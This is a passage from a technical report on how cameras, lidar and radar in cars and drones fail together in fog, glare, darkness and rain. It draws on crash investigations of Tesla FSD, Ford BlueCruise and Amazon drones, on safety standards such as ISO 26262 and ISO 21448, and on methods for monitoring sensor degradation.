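which means 30% fewer pedestrian crashes than expected. Repeating the calculation for crashes on dark roads takes account of how much each group drives there, as long as both groups are equally likely to be hit from behind per mile.

Cars with a pedestrian crash avoidance system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). The reduction was 32% in daylight and 33% in darkness with street lamps or other lighting. On unlit roads at night, crash risk did not differ between cars with and without the system.

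This agrees with AAA's 16 failures in 16 night runs, but darkness may not be the only reason. Unlit roads are often faster roads. At full braking a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 55 mph, five times as far as from 25 mph, so a system that detects a pedestrian at 22 metres would brake too late to stop from 55 mph even if darkness did not impair its detection. Only about 14% of American pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads, so there is also less data to estimate the effect, and a small benefit could go unnoticed.

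Unlit roads account for 36% of fatal pedestrian crashes. If the system prevented a third of fatal pedestrian crashes elsewhere and none on unlit roads, it would prevent about 21% of the total. Its effect on deaths may be smaller still, because fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds.

The cars in Cicchino's study are older than those that AAA tested in 2025. Manufacturers have since been working on night performance in response to the IIHS ratings, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. The crash records therefore cover systems that did worse in the dark than the newest ones do on a track.

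### Automated vehicles at dawn and dusk

In a matched case-control study in *Nature Communications*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In similar scenarios, the automated vehicles generally had a lower chance of crashing than the human-driven ones, except when turning (odds ratio 1.98) and at dawn or dusk (5.25). The data include only crashes and have no substitute for mileage, which makes these odds ratios much harder to interpret.

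It is tempting to read 5.25 as meaning that an automated vehicle is five times as dangerous at dusk as a human driver. It does not mean that. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles both by day and at dusk, while automated vehicles have 2 by day and 10 at dusk. If both drive the same share of their miles at dusk, the odds ratio is

(10 / 2) / (10 / 10) = 5

although the automated vehicles are never worse than the human drivers and are five times as safe by day. An odds ratio of 5 would also result if automated vehicles had the same crash rate as people in all conditions but drove five times as many dusk miles for every daylight mile. Only mileage by lighting condition could tell these cases apart.

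Police records omit many minor collisions between human drivers. This changes the odds ratio only if the omitted share differs between dusk and daytime, as it would if people were less likely to report a scrape in fading light.

A high odds ratio at dusk also doesn't identify the cause. The low sun may have dazzled a camera, or the light may have been too weak for it. The sun may also have dazzled a human driver who then hit the automated vehicle from behind, which would count as one of the automated vehicle's crashes. The result is weak evidence about machine perception, but it is a reason to collect mileage at dawn and dusk and to look at individual crashes.

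### Whether the radar helped

The best test of a backup sensor would be to compare cars with and without it. In Kidd and Spivey's study, all three cars had cameras and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not say which two, but two of the three cars hit the dummy in at least 84% of their trials, so at least one of the cars that hit it that often must have had radar. Subaru has long built its system around a pair of forward cameras, so the car without radar was probably the Forester, which hit the dummy only once.

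The Model 3 results support the same conclusion. The 2019 car had a radar and hit the dummy in all four night runs. The 2025 car, built after Tesla stopped fitting radar, avoided it in four of five. This shows that a car can improve greatly at night without radar, but not that removing the radar helped, because the cameras, computer and networks had also changed.

Radar could still be useful in the dark. The results would make sense if the software braked only for objects that the camera had already recognised, and used the radar mainly to measure their distance. Such a car would rely on the camera alone to recognise pedestrians, so darkness, a wet windscreen or misleading clothing could cause it to miss them. Manufacturers might accept this weakness to avoid the radar's false alarms.

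The tests can't confirm this explanation. Pedestrians reflect radio waves weakly, so the radar in an ordinary car may be unable to tell a person from the surrounding clutter, which would be a limit of the sensor. That is less plausible for the dummy car in the wet-windscreen test, since a car returns a strong echo. But the dummy car was stationary, and radar software often ignores stationary objects because a coarse radar cannot easily distinguish a stopped car from a sign or a bridge over the road. It is then hard to separate the software choice from the sensor limit it compensates for.

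Testers could learn more by driving the same car at the same dummy three times, once with nothing covered, once with the camera covered and once with the radar covered. This would work only if the car did not switch off its braking when it detected the blockage. If covering the radar made no difference at night, the radar would not be acting as a backup. If the car still braked with the camera covered, it would have a second way to detect the dummy.

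## Investigated crashes and stoppages in poor visibility

A test with a dummy pedestrian shows whether a car brakes, but not why. Accident investigators can demand the car's recorded data and ask the manufacturer what its software was designed to ignore. In the United States, two agencies do most of this work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars and can press a manufacturer to issue a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in all kinds of transport, but can only recommend changes.

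### Cameras alone: Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one of them, a 2021 Model Y hit and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, as Krisher reported for the Associated Press in *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). Another crash reportedly injured someone.

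FSD relies only on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, so a 2021 Model Y may have left the factory with radar, but FSD as NHTSA describes it would not have used it. The car has several cameras, but fog degrades the images from all of them, and a low sun ahead causes glare in those that face forward.

The driver is the intended backup, but looks through the same fog and into the same sun. Human eyes cope with a wider range of brightness than most cameras, and a driver can lower the sun visor, so the driver and the system won't always fail together. Their miss rates still rise in the same conditions, so their failures are positively correlated. A driver who has been supervising a car that drives well may also not realise that its sensors can no longer detect what is ahead.

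Tesla therefore introduced a degradation detection system when it began to remove radar. The software checks whether the cameras can still see well enough and warns the driver if they can't. Tesla sent it to existing cars as well as new ones. The investigation came to focus mainly on whether it works.

NHTSA closed the first phase of its investigation on 18 March 2026. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

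A warning just before a crash is of little use. Suppose a car is travelling at 105 km/h (65 mph) towards a stopped vehicle, and the alert sounds two seconds before impact. If the driver takes a second and a half to react, the car has about 15 metres left to brake. It needs about 43 metres to stop, so it would still hit the vehicle at about 85 km/h.

The degradation detection system uses the same cameras that fail to show the vehicle ahead. If dust makes a car fade into a pale background, the image may resemble an empty road on a hazy day, and the software could rate it as usable. NHTSA has not established that this happened. But a monitor that depends on the sensor it checks can fail from the same cause as that sensor. The A320's monitoring system similarly missed two vanes that had frozen at almost the same angle.

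### Nine crashes and an update

By March 2026, the number of crashes had risen from four to nine. In its summary, NHTSA lists one death, two "injury incidents" and one injury, but does not explain why there are more injury incidents than injuries. News reports differ on whether there were one or two injury crashes.

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it filed its report on the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had the cars been running it, though an earlier warning could affect a crash without preventing it.

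In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it claimed eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the camera chip's raw readings instead of a finished picture, which could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards. But a saturated pixel records no detail, and fog removes contrast before light reaches the lens. When NHTSA closed the first phase of its investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

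The same day, NHTSA opened the next phase, an engineering analysis called EA26002. This step is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, about 800,000 more than before, because it includes newer model years. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. Its concern now extends to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated".

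### "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The fourth concerns "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted during the first phase. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency asked for emails and meeting notes about the document, the test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

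The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* says the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss, but this is a guess. Such an analysis would be important evidence of what Tesla knew about the value of a second sensor. But the document's title would also fit an account of a single incident, or an argument for keeping radar that other engineers at Tesla rebutted.

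Other requests may be more useful for judging the cameras. NHTSA asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, along with the measured visibility or fog density where Tesla has it. These figures would come close to the miss rates by condition used in the covariance formula. The agency also asked how much time passes between an obscured stretch of road coming into view, the system recognizing it, and the alert.

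Two of NHTSA's requests to Tesla concern the balance between missed detections and false alarms. NHTSA asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and what tests it ran on the effect. It also asked for every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, including any increase in missed detections that came with it. Complaints about needless warnings give a company a reason to make them rarer or quieter, but in fog that may remove the only warning a driver gets.

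The letter also lists public statements about the system and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Elon Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has less reason to pay extra attention to the road in fog.

The investigation is narrower than its title suggests, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear". According to a footnote, wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may clear darkness, and an adjusted exposure may deal with a light source. A crash on a dark, rainy road might therefore not count, although in AAA's tests cars with working wipers still hit a dummy car when water covered the windscreen.

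Tesla had until 12 August to answer NHTSA's requests. A week before that, it asked for more time on eight of them, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA extended the deadline for those to 23 September, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The eight did not include the requests about detection distances and the change to the alert. In mid-October 2026, the investigation was still an engineering analysis and had not led to a recall, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

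### Camera and radar: two Fords at night

A car without radar depends on its cameras, but adding radar may not help. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both cars had a camera behind the windscreen, a medium-range radar behind the front bumper and four short-range radars at the corners. Both were using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel.

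At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) on a motorway in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The drivers of both stationary cars died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

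Darkness weakened the camera's signal but not the radar's, and a stationary car returns a strong radar echo. The reason the radar did not prevent the crash lies in how the software handled the radar's detections. The Mach-E had three functions that could have responded, each with its own rules, which Ford described to the NTSB.

| Function | What it needs | Stationary car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | Radar alone is enough for a moving object | Radar alone is apparently not enough |
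| Automatic emergency braking | Combined radar and camera data, with high confidence | Possible, but Ford would not expect it at high speed at night |
| Adaptive cruise control, part of BlueCruise | A detection that the software judges to be a real hazard | No response above 65 mph (105 km/h), by design |

The cruise control's rule applies to any object that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because signs, bridges and overpasses can look like stopped cars, especially from far away, and braking for them at high speed could cause a rear-end collision. Both Fords were above the 65 mph limit, so their cruise control would have ignored the stopped cars even if the camera and radar had both detected them perfectly.

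BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, and between 65 and 80 mph its cruise control disregarded stopped cars. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention that it ignored stopped cars at those speeds.

That left emergency braking, which should work at any speed the car can reach. It needed high confidence from the radar and camera together, so even a clear radar echo could not make the car brake if the camera's detection in the dark was too uncertain. The radar was still on, but neither sensor could trigger braking alone.

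As in the earlier example with two channels, requiring both to agree prevents false alarms but makes the car miss more obstacles than it would with one channel alone.

A broken-down car on an unlit motorway can expose two separate weaknesses at once. The darkness affects the camera, and because the car is stationary, its radar echo is hard to tell from that of a sign. Ford's representatives told the NTSB that, given high speed, a stationary vehicle, the movements of nearby cars and darkness, they would not expect the current generation of combined radar and camera systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were likely beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could do.

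Under these rules, a radar detection would probably not have been enough, but the rules don't show whether the radar detected the cars.

In both cases, a car ahead had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. A car ahead can hide a stopped car until it is too close to avoid. In San Antonio, however, the driver who swerved estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed between her lane change and the crash. At 120 km/h, the Ford covered 167 metres in five seconds, and it would have needed about 56 metres to stop at full braking. If her estimate is roughly right, the Ford had room to stop after the Honda came into view.

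### Drivers as the backup

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond. In San Antonio, the driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. He had received alerts to look back at the road, one 29 seconds before the impact and another 8 seconds before. In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. The NTSB listed the inability of Ford's system to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor in San Antonio. In Philadelphia, it listed the car's speed and the software that had permitted that speed.

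The NTSB attributed the drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on the automation. The better a car steers itself on an ordinary evening, the less its driver may watch the road, including when the car meets a rare obstacle it can't handle. Automation is therefore a coupling factor between the driver's failure and the car's, and more sensors might even strengthen it if they make the car seem more reliable.

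Ford's monitoring camera was supposed to prevent this, but it warned drivers only after they had looked away from the road for five seconds without interruption, and a brief glance back restarted the count. It also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same direction.

Speed made the Philadelphia crash worse. At the posted 45 mph, the car would have needed about 20 metres to stop instead of 53, and the rule against braking for stationary objects would not have applied. BlueCruise allowed drivers to set a speed well over the limit, and the car did not have to slow down for the work zone. Drivers could also switch off emergency braking for a trip and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB recommended that Ford end this option in new cars and restrict speeding. According to WardsAuto, NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise after learning of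 the two crashes.

### An earlier crash against a bright sky

Something similar happened eight years earlier in clear weather. On 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a road near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S that was running on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system. The car went under the trailer without braking, and its driver died. This Tesla had both a camera and a radar.

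Tesla said at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. A white surface against a white background has little contrast even in clear air. Musk added that the radar software filters out objects that look like overhead road signs to avoid false braking. The side of a high trailer, with open space beneath it, can look like a sign to a radar that hardly measures height.

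If that account is right, the radar received an echo from the trailer, but the software discounted it under its rule for dealing with signs. That left only the camera to detect the trailer, and it failed to do so against the bright sky. Bright light does not affect radar, so no single condition weakened both sensors.

The NTSB found in 2017 that Autopilot was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and did not do so. Mobileye, which supplied the camera technology, had also said that its emergency braking was meant for rear-end collisions, not crossing traffic. The car might therefore have failed to brake even with better contrast in its camera image. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way, together with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation.

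Modern radars that measure height could help with the trailer, since they can tell an object across the lane from one above it. They would help less with a stopped car beside a metal barrier, where the radar has to separate two strong echoes at the same height.

### Camera, lidar and radar: a fleet that stops together

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so a car that can't see well enough has to slow down, pull over or stop. In April 2023, several driverless Waymo cars stopped in dense early-morning fog and blocked a residential street in San Francisco, according to local press reports. Nobody was hurt. The cars carried cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo blamed the fog and said it would update its software to handle fog and parking better.

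Nothing published about the incident shows what each sensor detected. The physics of the sensors suggests that the cameras and lidars were both impaired and the radars hardly at all. If so, the car did not keep driving on radar alone, which is reasonable because it has to recognise kerbs, parked cars and people on foot. By the definition of a channel, the radar in such a car is a valuable aid but not a complete backup.

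Stopping is safer than driving blind, but cars in the same weather running the same software tend to stop at the same time. Suppose a company runs 300 cars, and each stops for ten minutes once in 500 hours because of an unrelated problem. On average, 0.1 cars are stopped at any moment, which a small team can handle. If fog stops a third of the fleet, 100 cars need help within the same few minutes. Staff who could rescue one car in ten minutes would be busy for hours, and some of the stopped cars might block the streets the staff need to use.

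An operator can avoid stranded cars by suspending its service before bad weather arrives, as Waymo did in the San Francisco Bay Area on 25 December 2025 after the authorities issued a flash flood warning. A suspension keeps the vehicles within their operational design domain, the conditions they were built for, but it stops the whole service at once. It reflects the company's caution and doesn't show how badly the sensors would have performed. Flooding also differs from fog because lidar may not measure the depth of water on a road reliably even in clear air.

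A stopped car can also be hit by other vehicles. The people who died in the two Ford crashes were in or beside stationary vehicles at night. When a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane in fog, the cars behind it must likewise detect a stationary vehicle in poor visibility, and their software may be designed to disregard objects that have never moved. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two other fatal crashes in the United States involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Poor visibility was not known to be a factor in either crash, but they show that a car standing still on a fast road is not necessarily safe.

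### Two drones in the rain

In December 2024, two of Amazon's new MK30 delivery drones crashed in light rain within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg reported in 2025, citing NTSB records, that faulty lidar readings had caused the software to register the drones as being on the ground and shut off their motors. One drone was about 66 metres up and the other about 56.

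Backscatter from drops close to the sensor could explain the error, since a lidar that registers these echoes as the ground will measure a height of almost zero.

Amazon's earlier model had small contact switches that closed when it stood on the ground, but the company left them out of the MK30. Using the switches alongside the lidar would have been a strong form of modality diversity, because rain in the air does not press a switch and the two sensors have few causes of failure in common. Software that cut the motors only when the lidar measured no height and the switch was closed should have kept both drones in the air. Amazon rejected the suggestion that the switches would have prevented the accidents. A switch can stick or fill with dirt, and the company may have had good reasons to remove it.

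The drones also show that requiring two sensors to agree is sometimes right. In the Fords, this rule kept the car from braking when only one sensor had a confident detection. In a drone, it would keep the motors running when only one sensor reported the ground, which is usually a safer mistake than stopping them in the air. Designers have to choose the rule for each action according to which error does more harm.

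Each drone lost its own height measurement, but the two crashes had a common cause because both drones ran the same software in the same rain. An identical drone sent up as a replacement would have been in the same danger.

### What case files leave out

Accident files describe how a failure happened much better than how often it happens. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as crash counts, and nobody outside the companies has the mileage for poor visibility. If Teslas drove a billion miles on FSD while the nine crashes occurred, and 1% of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, there was one known crash per 1.1 million such miles. If the share was 0.1%, there was one per 110,000. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so even a full answer would leave this share uncertain.

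The number of crashes is uncertain too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Of the nine cases, two are listed as coming from the manufacturer and seven from mandatory crash reports or the media. Ford had similar difficulty, learning of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators called. The Board itself knew of the crash only because a police officer had contacted it two days before that call. The Board concluded that the national crash data are probably not comprehensive, because manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes.

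Companies also withhold the part of a report most useful for studying causes. According to Popa, Tesla redacted the reasons in the two cases where its cars had stopped in traffic. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, US senator Edward Markey wrote to NHTSA in June 2026 that misleading safety figures from Tesla had exposed dangerous gaps in the agency's data (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Better mileage data would also help the companies if their cars are as safe as they claim.

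Even a complete list of crashes would give a distorted picture of redundancy, because a backup that works leaves no crash to investigate. Suppose the camera fails to detect a stopped car in 100 foggy encounters, and in 98 of them the radar detects it and the car brakes in time. Investigators would receive only the two cases in which the radar failed, and someone who read only those files might conclude that radar is useless in fog. The Williston and Ford crashes were selected in this way, so they can show that radar sometimes fails to help, but not that it seldom helps.

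Near misses become public mostly by chance. Digital Trends reported one driver's account that his Tesla, on FSD, failed to slow for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. The incident would have gone unrecorded if he had not described it. When radar prevents a crash, the driver may notice only firm braking.

Manufacturers could count such cases if their cars stored what each sensor detected whenever the sensors disagreed. The NTSB recommended that cars with partial automation record whether the system was available and engaged, which alerts it gave and which faults occurred. Its list does not specifically include each sensor's detections, which would let an engineer find the evenings when the radar detected a stopped car that the camera missed.

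## What safety standards require, and how vehicles detect that they cannot see

Safety standards require engineers to look for shared causes of failure before a car goes on sale. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but perform inadequately.

### Dependent failures in ISO 26262

Part 9 of ISO 26262 has a clause on dependent failures, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines as failures whose probability of occurring together "cannot be expressed as the simple product" of their separate probabilities. This means the covariance in the formula for joint misses is not zero.

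Dependent failure analysis matters most when a manufacturer relies on two independent parts to meet one strict requirement. Engineers have to check whether a single event could defeat both. Part 9 of ISO 26262 lists seven groups of possible causes, according to Young and Walker (2018), in *Qualifying Dependent Failure Analysis Within ISO26262*. One group is insufficient immunity to the environment. For a camera and a lidar on the same roof, an engineer might list summer heat, which could damage the electronics of both. Young and Walker point out that the standard has no easy way to judge how much dependence is acceptable, and propose a numerical grade for it.

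Fog does not belong on this list because it damages nothing. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) excludes from its scope the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they perform when working as designed.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers fog. Betschinske and colleagues summarize its steps, which for a car that has to brake for pedestrians would look like this:

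1. The engineers specify the system and identify its hazards, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian. They have to consider hazards outside the operational design domain too, since a car can drive into a fog bank by accident.
2. They set a limit for the remaining risk, for example that the car must cause no more harm than human drivers do.
3. They search for weaknesses and for the triggering conditions that expose them. Fog would be one such condition.
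4. If the risk is too high, they improve the system or restrict its use, then start again.
5. They test the known dangerous situations, look for unknown ones by driving on real roads, and keep monitoring the cars after the sale.

The fifth step is the hardest to do well for weather. In the standard's worked example of unnecessary braking, the engineers assume that dangerous events occur independently and at a constant rate per kilometre. Fog violates both assumptions because it concentrates the events on a few mornings.

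Suppose the limit is one event per million kilometres. Under the standard assumptions, 3 million kilometres without an event are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the car meets it. Now suppose events happen only in fog, once every 5,000 foggy kilometres. Customers drive 1% of their distance in fog, so they have an event every 500,000 kilometres, which is twice the allowed rate. If the test drivers avoid bad weather and drive only 0.1% of their distance in fog, the car still has a 55% chance of passing the test. If they drove 1% of their distance in fog, as customers do, the chance would be about 0.2%.

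### Can weather fall between the two standards?

ISO 21448 calls weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination "multiple-point functional insufficiencies". A camera and a lidar that both fail to detect a pedestrian in fog fit that description.

The gap is more likely to arise in practice. Dependent failure analysis covers causes that could defeat two channels at once, but only malfunctions. The second standard's search for triggering conditions includes weather, but a team can carry it out one sensor at a time. The team might then record fog as a weakness of the camera, with the lidar as the remedy, and as a weakness of the lidar, with the camera as the remedy, without noticing that both fail together. Checking whether each triggering condition could defeat several sensors at once would avoid this.

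Teams can also overlook problems with mixed causes, such as moisture in a cracked lens. Possenti and colleagues note that a sensor whose alignment drifts with age may fall under either standard, depending on the analysis. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may assume that the other is dealing with the problem.

### The scoring table in IEC 61508

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Part 6 of IEC 61508 offers a way to estimate β, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause. According to *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026), engineers answer 37 questions about eight kinds of protection and convert the total score into a value for β.

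Two of the eight kinds of question in the IEC (2010) method concern the environment. They include whether the equipment will always operate within the temperature, humidity, dust and vibration ranges for which it was tested, and whether it has passed recognized tests of immunity to such influences. A camera can earn full marks on both and still fail to detect a pedestrian in fog, because the tests establish that the camera keeps working, not that it can detect anything. IEC (2010) describes the method as one for "hardware-related common cause failures", so using it for fog would go beyond its purpose.

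The highest basic value of β for sensors, 10%, may also be too low. In the example with two identical cameras, the second camera missed 9% of the pedestrians that the first one missed, and 16% when the fog varied in density.

Govardhan Rao criticizes the questions as generic and tied to the technology of their time, and considers the estimates they produce often too pessimistic. For sensors in fog, the estimates could instead be too optimistic. Govardhan Rao also found in historical railway data that most common-cause failures arose in operation, whereas the questions focus mainly on design.

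### Newer documents for automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the causes of inadequate outputs from neural networks, such as a lack of foggy pictures in the training data. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft that considered about the same amount of road testing appropriate for current driver assistance and for a car that drives itself under some conditions. They warn that calculating the test distance for automated driving the same way as for driver assistance gives an impractical amount of testing.

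UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is safe. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) note in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* that the standard does not prescribe any particular technology. A manufacturer that relies on redundant sensors would therefore need evidence that they rarely fail together, but could choose how to obtain it.

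### One analysis, step by step

For example, a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with its own detection software, might have to stop for a pedestrian in dark clothes on a foggy day.

The analyst first lists the channels. The camera and the lidar qualify if each can detect the pedestrian on its own. The radar qualifies only if its software can recognize a pedestrian without the camera and doesn't ignore people who are standing still.

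Next comes the shared exposure. The camera and the lidar share the fog, while the radar is exposed mainly to water on its cover.

The third step is to work out the remaining capability. Suppose the camera network needs a pedestrian to keep a quarter of her contrast, the lidar can detect her at 200 metres in clear air, and the radar at 100 metres. The distance the car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

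where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With half a second and 5 metres per second squared, a cautious value for a wet road, each range gives a highest safe speed:

| Channel | Range, visibility 100 m | Highest safe speed | Range, visibility 50 m | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 35 m | 59 km/h | 18 m | 40 km/h |
| Lidar | 41 m | 64 km/h | 26 m | 50 km/h |
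| Radar | 98 m | 104 km/h | 98 m | 104 km/h |

If the radar does not count as a full channel for detecting pedestrians, the car has to stay below 59 km/h in the thinner fog to keep two working channels, the camera and the lidar. But the ranges of both shrink as the fog thickens. A car still travelling at 59 km/h when visibility drops to 50 metres needs 35 metres to stop. The lidar detects a pedestrian before the camera does, but only at 26 metres, and the car hits her at about 34 km/h. The safe speed therefore depends on how thick the fog might become before the car can slow down, as well as on how thick it is now.

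The last step is the fallback. At 40 km/h on a motorway, the car is a hazard to faster traffic, so it should leave at the next exit or stop away from the lanes. It also has to slow down before it enters the fog. Braking from 100 to 59 km/h at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes 84 metres, and a car that starts braking only once inside the fog will travel that distance too fast for its camera and lidar.

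### What is left when every sensor is weak

The strongest protection is to avoid driving in bad weather. ISO 21448 allows engineers to restrict a function when they cannot make it safe enough, and an operator can check weather forecasts and reports from other cars before a trip. A car can still encounter local fog on the way.

Washers and heaters keep the sensors clear, but the cleaning system can become a coupling factor if every sensor depends on one tank or pump. Suppose ten sensors each need 20 millilitres of fluid a minute in heavy spray. A five-litre tank would be empty after 25 minutes, and all ten sensors would get dirty at once.

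A car can respond to fog in the air only by slowing down, handing over to a driver or stopping. All three depend on its software detecting the loss of visibility.

### How monitors work

Possenti and colleagues recommend measuring each sensor's own condition to detect the effects of weather and damage, comparing sensors to detect misalignment, and checking time stamps to detect missing or outdated data. The monitor also has to account for how long a fault lasts, so that a car stops for dense fog but not for a splash that clears in a second.

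Software can measure the sharpness, brightness and contrast of a camera's pictures, but none of these measures is reliable alone. In the Ingolstadt hall, Sezgin and colleagues found that fog gave the blurriest daytime pictures, but pictures taken at night were even blurrier. Fog also made pictures brighter by day and by night, because the droplets scattered light across much of the frame.

Useful measures of how well a lidar can see include the distance to the nearest point, the density of points and the strength of the echoes. In dry air, the nearest point is usually on the ground, at a distance set by the sensor's height. In fog or rain, it is much closer because the lidar detects the droplets. Echo strength can be misleading. The average was highest in fog, the worst condition, because the ring of false points around the lidar was so bright. Software that treats strong echoes as a sign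 that the lidar can see well would therefore rate fog as the best condition.

Sezgin and colleagues combined such measures using fuzzy logic, which lets a value count as partly "low" and partly "medium" and applies simple rules to produce a rating of the sensor. They preferred it to a neural network because engineers can inspect the rules. The researchers graded each sensor's performance on the test car as good, moderate or poor, and a search program adjusted the rules until they matched those grades. For radar and lidar, they built a separate set of rules for every two metres of distance.

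The monitor rated a lidar recording in fog as good close to the sensor and worse farther away, as expected from the physics. It rated a camera picture in daytime fog as good and one in night-time fog as moderate. The detected box fitted the car closely in the daytime picture but was too large in the night-time one. In light rain, the monitor also marked the area near the radar where raindrops produced echoes. These are single examples from the same hall with the same kind of target. Sezgin and colleagues give no error rate and call for tests in real conditions.

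### Diagnostic graphs

Antonante and colleagues instead compared the results of different parts of the perception system. They ran Baidu's Apollo in a simulator. Apollo produces four lists of obstacles, from the camera, the lidar, the radar and the software that fuses them. The monitor compares every pair of lists with three tests, which makes 18 in all:

- Do the lists contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both sensors cover?
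- Are matching obstacles less than 2.5 metres apart?
- Do matching obstacles have the same class, such as "car"?

A failed test shows that one of the two lists is wrong, but not which one. The diagnostic graph connects each test to the parts that could have made it fail, and an algorithm searches for the most plausible explanation. If both tests involving the camera fail while the lidar and the radar agree, the camera is probably at fault.

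The best method for finding faulty parts identified the state of each part correctly in 93.3% of cases, compared with 84.9% for a simple rule that marks every part involved in a failed test as faulty. These figures include healthy parts correctly identified as healthy, so the detection rate is more informative. The best method found about 67% of the real faults, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real. For detecting whether anything was wrong at all, raising an alarm whenever a test failed was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the best method. A car that only needs to know when to slow down may therefore do better with the simple alarm.

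In another test, a simulated deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 30 km/h and needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten repetitions at different times of day and in different weather, including fog and rain, the monitor raised no false alarms and gave 7.5 seconds of warning on average.

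### Why comparing sensors fails in shared weather

The deer test also exposed a weakness in the method. As the car came closer, the deer moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's, and for a few metres both the camera and the lidar missed it. Because their lists of obstacles agreed, no test failed and the monitor reported no fault. Antonante and colleagues suggest that the software could remember the deer, since an obstacle that leaves one sensor's field of view has probably not vanished. But this would not help with an obstacle that no sensor had yet detected.

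The arithmetic of the problem is simple. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian with probability θ, independently within a given fog. They disagree with probability

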